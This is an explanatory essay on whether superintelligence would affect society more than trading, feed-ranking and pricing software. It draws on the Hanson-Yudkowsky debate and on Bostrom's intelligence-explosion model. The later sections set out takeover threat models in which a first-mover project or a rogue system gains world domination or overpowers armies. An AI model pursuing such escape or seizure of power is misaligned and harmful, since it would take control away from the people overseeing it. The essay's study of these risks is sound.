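# Would a superintelligence affect society far more than trading and optimisation systems do?

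## What is being compared: two separate claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all kinds of mental work. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what such a system would do to society, and they often compare it with existing software that trades shares, sets air fares or ranks what people read online. Some expect superintelligence to have far greater effects than this software has. Others accept that it could transform the economy but expect ordinary competition to keep any single system from dominating. Still others think even the overall effect would be much smaller than that.

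### Narrow systems, general models and superintelligence

A narrow system is software that does one kind of task and cannot do others. A share-trading program, for example, reads prices and orders from an exchange, estimates which way a price will move in the next fraction of a second, and sends an order to buy or sell. It may do this better than any person, but it cannot translate a letter or even explain its own trades to a regulator.

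The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, draws the line in the same place. He cares whether a system has a narrow range of ability or can solve problems generally, and much less about where artificial intelligence ends and ordinary software begins. In his example, engineers found a special-purpose algorithm that plays chess superbly on fast enough processors but does nothing else. People had once reasonably supposed that a machine would need a good deal of general intelligence to play like a grandmaster, since it would have to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly and perhaps model its opponent's thinking.

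In 2014 Bostrom could still write that essentially every AI system in use was narrow, but general models are now in use too. A general model is one that people can use for many unrelated tasks. The models behind today's chatbots, for example, write code, translate and answer medical questions with one set of trained parameters. A superintelligence would go further. Wikipedia quotes Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Fritz, a chess program far stronger than any human player, does not qualify because it can only play chess. The definition leaves open how large the margin must be and how many domains count. A general model can be much better than every expert at some tasks and worse than a competent clerk at others, and it is unclear whether such a model would qualify.

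### Why speed is not enough

Trading programs are also far faster than human traders. Some of them seek profit from price movements that last milliseconds. Bostrom notes that at this timescale, the delay of a signal in an optical cable matters enough for firms to place their computers near the exchange. If superintelligence were just very fast thinking, the stock market would already have had a limited form of it for years.

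The computer scientist Yorick Wilks argues in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), a lecture at Gresham College in London, that speed is not sufficient for intelligence. His main example is the calculator, which has done arithmetic at superhuman speed for decades, though no one considers it intelligent. He notes that trading algorithms have made fortunes through speed, but doubts that a teacher or diplomat who merely thought very fast would be a great success. Wilks says that IBM's Watson program beat the two greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* largely because it could always press the buzzer sooner, having no nerves between brain and arm. Bostrom had suggested that a Watson stocked with the whole Library of Congress would be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks disagrees because, he says, the program never understood the texts it searched.

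He adds that the physical world still limits what a fast mind can do. Someone with such a mind could compute statistics about the names in a telephone directory while leafing through it, but their hands would turn the pages at the usual pace. Turning the pages is a bottleneck, a slow task or scarce resource that limits the gain from speeding up other tasks.

Wilks's calculator example shows that speed at one task is not superintelligence, which is less than Wilks wants it to show. It doesn't address a mind as broad as a person's that runs a million times faster, and nobody has decades of experience with such a mind.

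### How large the effect is, and who holds it

The question of whether superintelligence would affect society far more than trading programs do combines two claims. The first claim is that superintelligent systems would together change output, institutions and lives far more than narrow systems have. The combined change from all systems of a kind is their total effect. The second claim is that a single system would hold most of the resulting power. Concentration is the share of the total effect, or of the world's resources, that one system or its owner controls.

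The two claims concern different quantities: the total effect, *T*, measured as extra output, and the leader's share of it, *s*. The leader gains *s* × *T*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading programs raise world output by 1 per cent and one firm captures nine tenths of the increase. Concentration is extreme, and the firm gains 0.9 per cent of world output. Now suppose that superintelligent systems double world output and the most successful of them captures a twentieth of the increase. Its gain is 5 per cent of the original world output, which is more than five times the trading firm's gain but only a fortieth of the new economy.

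A 2020 exchange about trading firms concerned *T* alone. It took place in the comments under Shah (2020), *Forecasting transformative AI timelines using biological anchors*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter. One participant suggested that a company building trading software might be the first to produce transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Such a company can use its profits as a training signal. It can also limit everyday losses by capping the fraction of its fund that the software controls, so it might never have a commercial reason to stop making the software more capable. The person who replied, probably Shah himself, flatly predicted that this route would not lead to transformative AI, saying they could not see how an algorithmic trading system would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had.

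The writer allowed that a trading system would reshape the world if it were really a near-omniscient superintelligence that its makers had mistaken for something less capable, though it would do so because it was a superintelligence. The writer thought it unlikely that a trading system would be that capable, or that its makers would fail to notice. The reply is a weak argument, but the exception is useful. "Trading system" describes the job a system does, and how far the system could change society depends on what else it can do.

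The industrial revolution is a high standard to match. Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years under industry. Industry therefore made growth roughly 140 times faster. Another jump of similar size would have the economy doubling about every two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on extending the pattern, which is more useful for judging how large such a change would be than for predicting one.

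### The debate at Jane Street

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated only the question of concentration on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a quantitative trading firm. Hanson teaches at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with smarter-than-human AI. They had already argued the matter at length in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

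Their subject goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. If the loop runs inside one project and outpaces the rest of the world combined, the explosion is local. The first mover is the project that reaches a new level of capability before its rivals, and its lead is how long the next project takes to catch up to that level. Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to allow complete world domination.

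In their 2011 Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky argued for, and Hanson against, the motion that, "compared to the farming and industrial revolutions", the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". This wording comes from Hanson's blog post of 3 July, *Debating Yudkowsky*. Neither man is sure of the exact motion at the start of the debate transcript (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*).

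Before the debate, 45 people in the audience supported the motion, Yudkowsky's side, and 40 opposed it, Hanson's side. Afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it, so Yudkowsky had lost 13 supporters and Hanson 7. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. Hanson put his claim to have won in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

The motion is entirely about the share of the world that first movers would control, and it is weaker than most of what the two men said about it. In Hanson's account of the earlier revolutions, Edinburgh gained something from starting the industrial one, and the first farmers spread over about half of the territory while their neighbours copied them and took the rest. First movers in AI could do much better than that and still fall well short of ruling the world. The discussion kept returning to a single AI in a basement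 that takes over everything within weeks, but a listener who found that story absurd could consistently have voted for the motion.

The speakers had similar views on the total effect. Hanson thought it quite likely that machine intelligence would make the world economy grow much faster, with everyone sharing and trading the improvements. A man in the audience asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, would be enough to take over the present world. Hanson had no doubt that it would. Yudkowsky held up a mobile phone and asked whether something that small would be enough, and Hanson said it probably would.

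Even so, the two claims kept getting mixed up. Hanson remarked that decades of computers had not greatly changed the economy's growth rate, which is relevant to the total effect but hardly to the motion. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets. He eventually asked to split the question in two: "Does that potential exist?" and "Is that potential centralized?" He suspected Hanson of switching between denying that a large gap in ability existed and saying that many projects would cross it together.

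Evidence on one claim can still bear on the other. Another listener asked whether a local explosion would be more likely if machines took less time to go from a tenth as effective as people to ten times as effective at work such as designing better AI. Both speakers agreed that it would, provided all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson insisted on that condition because a project that needed a year would be slow in a world economy that doubled every month.

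### Where the main positions fall

A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Yudkowsky accepts both. By Wilks's account Bostrom does too, arguing strongly that a superintelligence would be a "singleton", the only one of its kind. Wilks asks why several should not cooperate instead. Hanson accepts that the total effect would be large, but not that it would be concentrated. Barnett takes a similar view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts. He thinks it more likely than not that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and he expects AIs with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property.

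When the 2008 debate came out as an e-book, a blogger at the economics site Econlib (2013) wrote that a superintelligence, if one came, would come gradually and in a decentralised way. The blogger was surprised that Hanson even granted superintelligence was plausible.

| | One system or its owner holds most of the power | Power stays divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Total effect far larger than that of narrow systems** | Yudkowsky; Bostrom, on Wilks's reading | Hanson; Barnett |
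| **Total effect not far larger** | A firm that captures nearly all of a modest gain (a possible case, with no advocate among these writers) | Econlib, with a reservation |

However, doubting that superintelligence will ever exist is different from doubting that it would matter if it did. People who expect advanced AI to affect society about as much as the internet did, by raising productivity and changing habits, fit the bottom right of the table better.

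### What to measure

Output is the natural measure of total effect, and growth rates allow a comparison with farming and industry. But it is a poor measure of concentration, since an economy can double whether it has one owner or a billion. It is also an odd measure for trading software, because when a firm profits from its order arriving a millisecond earlier, much of the profit is another trader's loss and output hardly rises.

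The leader's share of wealth is the better measure of concentration. Control over decisions is broader, because a system can steer resources it does not own, and the Jane Street motion used the word "control". But counting decisions can mislead. When Bostrom wrote, high-frequency trading programs accounted for more than half of the shares traded on American markets. They made an enormous number of decisions, but these were spread over competing firms and each concerned a trade.

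Harm doesn't fit neatly under either claim. Bostrom describes the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated selling briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets, and then calls the threat from those programs fundamentally different from the one that concerns him in superintelligence. That larger threat need not come from a single system that escapes control, though many writers describe it that way. *The Problem*, a document that urges governments to act against catastrophe, bases its case on the premises that ability has no ceiling at the human level and that building superintelligences with the wrong goals is lethally dangerous. Neither premise requires that there be only one superintelligence. Michael Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, goes further and locates the basic danger in the raw power that superintelligence would confer and in the lower barriers to making dangerous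 technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. On his view, people who find a rogue superintelligence implausible have wrongly dismissed the risk of catastrophe along with it. If there were a thousand evenly matched systems, each obedient to its owner, power would hardly be concentrated at all, but one owner with a recipe for a plague would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

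## What trading and optimisation systems have done so far

Trading programs are the best-documented narrow systems, because exchanges log every order and regulators can demand the logs. Outsiders know less about the software that ranks posts or sets prices, though researchers have run large experiments on feed ranking and used public price data to trace pricing software.

### The size of automated trading

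In high-frequency trading, programs send and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. American law does not define the practice, so estimates of its size vary. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) put it at roughly 55 per cent of share trading in the United States and about 40 per cent in Europe. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts the European share between 24 and 43 per cent.

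Plenty of automated trading is slower than this. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares often hands the order to a program that sells them in small pieces over several hours. Automated trading is also common in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Gizmodo reported on a study of eight futures markets by the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which found that programs made at least 70 per cent of the trades in every market except livestock.

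Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, now earns more from trading than several of the largest investment banks. Its net trading revenue was $39.6 billion in 2025, against $35.8 billion at JPMorgan. The Reuters reporter Anirban Sen put two of its rivals, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities, at about $12.3 billion and $12.2 billion. Citadel Securities took in more than $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Jane Street had passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026, despite a July loss that Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, put at about $15 billion.

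Non-bank trading firms together took in $114 billion in 2025, about 0.1 per cent of world output, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Banks took in another $260.7 billion from trading. The $114 billion overstates what trading software earned, because only $30.2 billion of it came from market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell and earning the difference between the two prices. The rest came from firms trading and investing their own capital, which at Jane Street includes gains on stakes in private companies such as the AI developer Anthropic. Programs that trade in milliseconds had little to do with those gains, or with the part of Jane Street's July loss that came from its investment in a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies.

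Revenue is also a poor measure of what everyone else gained. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites 2011 research that found algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quoted prices more informative, which benefits anyone who trades. Those findings don't show whether finance as a whole became cheaper, which the economist Thomas Philippon has spent years trying to measure.

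Philippon calculates the unit cost of American finance, the yearly price of keeping a dollar of assets in the system, by dividing the industry's total income by the quantity of loans, shares, bonds and deposits it creates and looks after. In the first draft of *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2011) found that this cost was higher than a century earlier. Better information technology seemed to have gone into more trading, whose social value he found hard to assess. The New Republic's *The Shocking Inefficiency of Wall Street* reported his early range for the unit cost as 1.3 to 2.3 per cent of assets, with a rising trend since 1970.

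He later softened this. In the 2012 version, Philippon put the cost at around 2 per cent and stressed that the mix of borrowers matters, since a bank must do more checking before it lends to a young company than to an established railway. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015 gives 1.5 to 2 per cent over 130 years. The remaining claim is that finance has not become much cheaper, which is milder than saying it has become less efficient. Trading is only one part of finance, so a large fall in the cost of trading shares could have little visible effect on Philippon's total. But banks and exchanges have used computers for half a century, and a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution ought to be visible in a number like this.

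### What the race for speed costs

Much of the effort in fast trading goes into winning races. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.00, and a move in the futures market then makes the share worth £10.02. For a moment the old offer is still open. Several firms try to buy at £10.00 while the market maker tries to cancel, and whoever reaches the exchange first gets the two pence.

When high-frequency traders race to act first, ordinary market data list only the winner. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which also contain the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The records covered the companies of the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015. A failed attempt that arrives just after a successful one reveals a race. The public data feed from CME,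 the large Chicago futures exchange, omits failed attempts (*Packets, Transactions and Queues*, 2026), so outsiders cannot count races there in the same way.

Races for a large company's shares happened about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. They made up about a fifth of all trading volume. The average prize was about half of the smallest step by which a price can move. Together, the races amounted to a tax of roughly half a basis point on trading, or $5 on every $100,000 traded. Aquilina and his co-authors estimate that the cost of trading would fall by 17 per cent if exchanges changed their rules to remove the races. They put the sums at stake at about $5 billion a year in the world's share markets. That last figure extrapolates from one exchange's results for one autumn and leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, so it is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

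Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*. In the terms used earlier, *s* is high because a few firms dominate the activity, and *T* is small because it is worth $5 billion a year in a world economy of more than $110 trillion.

The leading firms also have to keep getting faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others, but once all have paid, none is better off than if all had stayed slow. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) followed two securities that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York, whose prices sometimes drift apart briefly. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and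 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed, but a firm that was just fast enough in 2005 would have missed nearly all the gaps in 2011 if it had not become faster.

### Why a trading advantage has a ceiling

Copying is one limit on what a trader can earn from an advantage. The other, which would remain even if nobody copied, is that a large order moves the price against the trader. A large buyer, for example, buys from the cheapest sellers first and then has to pay the rest more.

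The arithmetic is short. Let *V* be the value of all trading in a market in one day, and *Q* the amount that our trader buys. Let *a* be the predicted gain on each dollar, and *c* a coefficient for how strongly orders move the price. Researchers have found in many markets that the cost per dollar grows roughly with the square root of the order's share of volume. The profit is then

*Q*(*a* − *c*√(*Q*/*V*)).

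Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* = (3/2)*c*√(*Q*/*V*), so the most profitable order size is *Q* = *V*(2*a*/3*c*)². At that size, the trader loses two thirds of the predicted gain to the price movement the order causes and keeps one third, for a profit of 4*a*³*V*/(27*c*²).

If a share has $1 billion of daily trading, a predicted gain of 0.3 per cent and a *c* of 2 per cent, the most profitable order is 1 per cent of daily volume, or $10 million, which earns $10,000. An order of $22.5 million makes no profit, and one of $100 million would lose about $330,000 even if the prediction were correct. An imaginary market of a thousand such shares, traded on 250 days a year, would yield $2.5 billion a year, which is a lot for a firm but very little relative to the world economy.

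But the profit per share is proportional to the cube of *a*, so it rises eightfold, to $80,000, if the trader's predictions become twice as good. The formula therefore doesn't show that a far better predictor would be limited to roughly what today's firms earn.

The formula also stops holding well before it gives very large answers. The square-root rule comes from orders that make up a modest part of a day's trading. Once *a* exceeds one and a half times *c*, or 3 per cent in the example, the best order comes out larger than the entire market, which is impossible. The formula also treats *V* and *c* as fixed, but people who keep losing to the same counterparty quote worse prices or stop trading, so *V* falls and *c* rises. A trader therefore cannot take more from a market than the other participants are willing to lose.

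The best-known case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Gregory Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66 per cent a year before fees. Ten billion dollars growing at that rate would pass $1.5 trillion after ten years and $250 trillion after twenty, more than double what the world produces in a year. Instead, Renaissance held the fund at around $10 billion, paid out the profits, and removed outside investors to reserve the fund's limited capacity for its own staff.

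Renaissance also runs much larger funds for outsiders, which hold their positions for longer. In 2020 Medallion gained 76 per cent while the biggest of these lost about a fifth. Even with the same researchers and computers, the firm could not carry its advantage over to larger, slower trades. Because Renaissance is secretive, outsiders cannot check how it chose the cap. Still, its owners had a strong incentive to raise the cap if they could, and they left it roughly where it was.

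### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs are also known for failing suddenly. The longest official account comes from the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. It appears on the page for the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

Prices had been falling all day on bad news from Europe. At 2.32 in the afternoon, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued the contracts at over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

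That rule relies on heavy trading being a sign of many willing buyers, which it is on most days. On this day, high-frequency firms bought the first contracts, and by 2.41 they had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. These firms avoid holding positions for long, so they began to sell, largely to one another. Passing the same contracts back and forth raised the trading volume, and the fund manager's program responded by selling faster. The sale took about twenty minutes, compared with more than five hours for one of similar size earlier that year.

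FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45. By then, all the investors selling for longer-term reasons had sold about 80,000 net, while those buying for such reasons had bought only 50,000. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000, roughly nine times the most that the high-frequency firms had held. Traders who exploit price differences between markets bought many of them and covered themselves by selling shares and index funds in New York. This spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes.

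In the 14 seconds before 2.45:28, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped 1.7 per cent in that time. Then a CME safeguard, which halts trading automatically when the next trades would push the price too far, stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2.51.

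The worst disruption to individual shares came next. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved violently, and when they all stopped at once there was almost nobody left to trade with. Incoming orders were matched with placeholder quotes that no one had expected to use, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. By 3.00 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

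Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used account-level records of every E-Mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This means that these traders did not start the crash, but also that the market could not rely on them in an emergency, because they kept trading as they did on quiet days, when they hold only small positions.

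The single large sale's share of the blame is still disputed, since other people did most of the longer-term selling. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. His software had been placing and cancelling large sell orders that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws two lessons from the 2010 flash crash. The first is that a program will keep applying a normally sound rule even when anyone watching could see that it no longer makes sense. The second is that automation also ended the crash, because CME's engineers had foreseen that trouble could come too fast for people to react and had built a trading halt that triggered automatically. Both lessons seem right, but the second depends on the engineers having known what kind of failure to expect, and a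 price moving too far too fast is about the easiest kind to specify in advance.

### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, was a more ordinary software accident. According to an SEC order of October 2013, a technician installing new code on eight servers before the market opened on 1 August 2012 missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight had since abandoned. When trading started, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran the abandoned function, which kept sending orders because it no longer received confirmation that earlier ones had gone through.

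Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made them run the old function too. In 45 minutes, the system made 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and a rival, Getco, acquired it the following year.

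Knight did not survive the loss as an independent company, but most of the money went to the other parties to its trades. Customers moved to other brokers, and the exchanges opened as usual the next morning.

### Feed ranking

The software behind a social media feed predicts how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. It reaches billions of people, many of whom blame it for political hostility. Outside researchers have difficulty testing that claim, so in 2020 a group of academics agreed with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments during the American presidential election.

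In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen part of each group got a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those on Facebook spent roughly a fifth less time on the site. They saw more political posts and over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts. Their political views, their feelings about the other party and their knowledge of politics did not measurably change.

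A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023), cut the posts users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Again, attitudes did not measurably change, and the sample of 23,000 was large enough to rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group saw unusually little of it. This is a fair criticism of the result on untrustworthy sources, but it does less to explain why attitudes did not change in either experiment.

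A different approach did change how people felt about the other political party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without the platform's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. Americans' feelings about the other party had taken about three years to shift by that much. Nobody knows how long the change would have lasted.

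*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why switching off the ranking on Facebook did so little. The researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, but those who moved the other way did not become less conservative. People had begun following conservative activists while the ranking was on, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If that is typical, the Meta experiments measured the effect of removing a long-standing influence, which can be close to zero even if the influence was once considerable.

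All of these experiments are limited because they compare one user with another in a society where nearly everybody's feed is ranked. If politicians and newspapers have changed their style to suit the ranking, that affects both groups equally and doesn't show up in the comparison. Two points in a hundred is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a changed feed does to its reader in the short run, but there is no good estimate of how fifteen years of ranking have affected public life.

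### Petrol prices

Pricing software tracks demand and competitors' prices, and adjusts its owner's prices to raise profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) studied its use at German petrol stations, where it became widely available around 2017. By law, these stations report every price change to a public database.

Stations don't announce what software they use, so the four economists looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, change them by different amounts, or react faster to a neighbour's price changes. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened at about the same time. Because adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, the economists used the adoption decisions of the brand's other stations, which reflect head office policy more than local conditions.

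Stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost) by 9 per cent on average. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing. Where two stations competed with each other, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. That rise took about a year to appear. This pattern is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, as learning programs have also done in simulated share markets. Better demand forecasting explains the pattern less well, because it would have helped the isolated stations too.

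The weakness in this evidence is that adoption is a guess from behaviour. The margin is a small part of the price of a litre, so a 28 per cent rise in it would have added only a cent or two to what drivers paid per litre. Across a country, that still moves a lot of money from drivers to petrol companies.

### How far the effects travel

Narrow systems already reach about as far as anything could. They handle most share trades and determine what billions of people read first. The effects researchers have measured are much smaller than that reach would suggest, and nearly all of them fall on people who use the market, site or petrol station where the system runs. The program that sold E-Minis into a collapsing market could only sell E-Minis, and Knight's servers had no way to try to recover the money they lost.

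Feed ranking may be an exception, because readers vote and talk to one another, and the experiments are badly suited to measuring effects that spread that way. A smaller exception is the use of trading profits. Jane Street used its profits to invest early in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and those companies may well matter more to the world than faster share trading does. But people at Jane Street chose those investments, and the trading programs had only earned some of the money.

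## The case that superintelligence would differ in kind

Yudkowsky and Bostrom hold that a superintelligence would be far more than a better trading program. Yudkowsky argued this at Jane Street in 2011 and again, with Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website answers objections at length. Bostrom's version is in *Superintelligence*. Put together, their argument goes like this:

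1. Intelligence is what produces technology. A better trading program changes trading, but better intelligence changes every later invention.
2. Small differences between brains can have enormous effects. Human brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees, which take no part in the economy.
3. Software has advantages that brains lack. People can copy it, run it on faster hardware, and inspect and change its parts.
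4. Designing AI is intellectual work. A system that is good at it can build a better successor, which can build a better one still.
5. A system far more capable than people would not have to wait for human factories and laboratories, because it would find quicker ways to act on the physical world.
6. If all this happens fast enough, the first project to get there gains a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals catch up.

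The first five steps concern the total effect, and the sixth introduces concentration. A person can reject the sixth step and still accept the rest.

### Chimpanzees and laptops

Yudkowsky told his audience that intelligence had ultimately produced the chairs, the floor and the projectors in the room. He called interplanetary travel and a cure for cancer "technological trivia" compared with a change in intelligence itself. In the debate transcript, he adds that an ancient Greek could not have imagined the modern world but would have come much closer than a chimpanzee, because human brains have hardly changed since then.

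Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as ours, and the two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he considers too recent for evolution to have added much new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. He concludes that enlarging a single mind can achieve far more than adding more minds of the original size.

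Yudkowsky and Soares return to the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an answer on the book's website. They write that our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, but the results were not gradual. They compare this to a pile of uranium. As the pile grows, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly, but once that number passes one, the reaction grows exponentially instead of dying out.

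The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that a modest physical difference can have an enormous effect on the world, since it has happened once. It is much weaker evidence about what AI developers will find. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that the leap might need a new design and another decade of research. They also report that OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 1.8 trillion, by an unofficial estimate, in GPT-4. That thousandfold increase in four years made the models far more useful, but it did not put them as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees, so the threshold does not seem to be a matter of size alone. Hanson attributes the human lead to language and shared culture, not brain design.

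Yudkowsky compared the speed of his laptop, about two billion cycles a second, with that of his brain, which he put at 200. A program that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. But clock rates are a poor guide to speed of thought, because billions of neurons in the brain work at once. Later in the debate he conceded that the first simulated human brain might run at a thousandth of human speed or at a thousand times human speed, depending on the price of computing.

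Copying may give AI an important advantage over human workers. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, and the next engineer takes just as long. But a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its computers can hold. An AI could also run controlled experiments on its own reasoning and keep the changes that helped, which people can't do with a brain.

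Trading programs are already fast and easy to copy, though. Copying a program that can only trade produces more trading, so speed and copying would change society far more if the system could do many kinds of work.

### From Good's loop to world domination

Good thought that once a machine could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

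Good's premise that each machine can design a better one doesn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first system makes its successor 100 per cent better, the next manages 50 per cent, the next 25, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but ability levels off at just under five times its starting level. The argument also needs a claim about how the difficulty of each improvement compares with the ability of the system attempting it.

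In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement requires. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out this model in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and then argues against it.

Let *I* be the system's intelligence, and set it to 1 at the moment when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. Outside effort stays at 1, so total effort is 1 + *I*. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. This gives

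d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 + *I*),

where *k* is set so that outside effort alone would double *I* every 18 months. Solving the equation, *I* doubles after 7.5 months, passes 1,000 shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. No real quantity does that, so the model must fail before then, but it could still hold for long enough to matter.

The same equation shows how a modest lead could turn into a decisive strategic advantage. If two projects follow this curve and stay three months apart, the first is 28 per cent more capable when the second reaches the starting point. Fourteen months later the first is more than four times as capable as the second, and over the next month the gap grows without limit. Bostrom thinks it highly likely that the climb to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years. On that timescale, he argues, one project would probably finish before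 any rival could respond, and its system could then form a singleton.

This worked example assumes that the second project copies nothing from the first. A small project would also have to grow a great deal to rival the rest of the world. In the comments under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that a project needn't outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the armies, or steal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget producing only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets seized by force than to get away with stealing other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast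 jump in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone.

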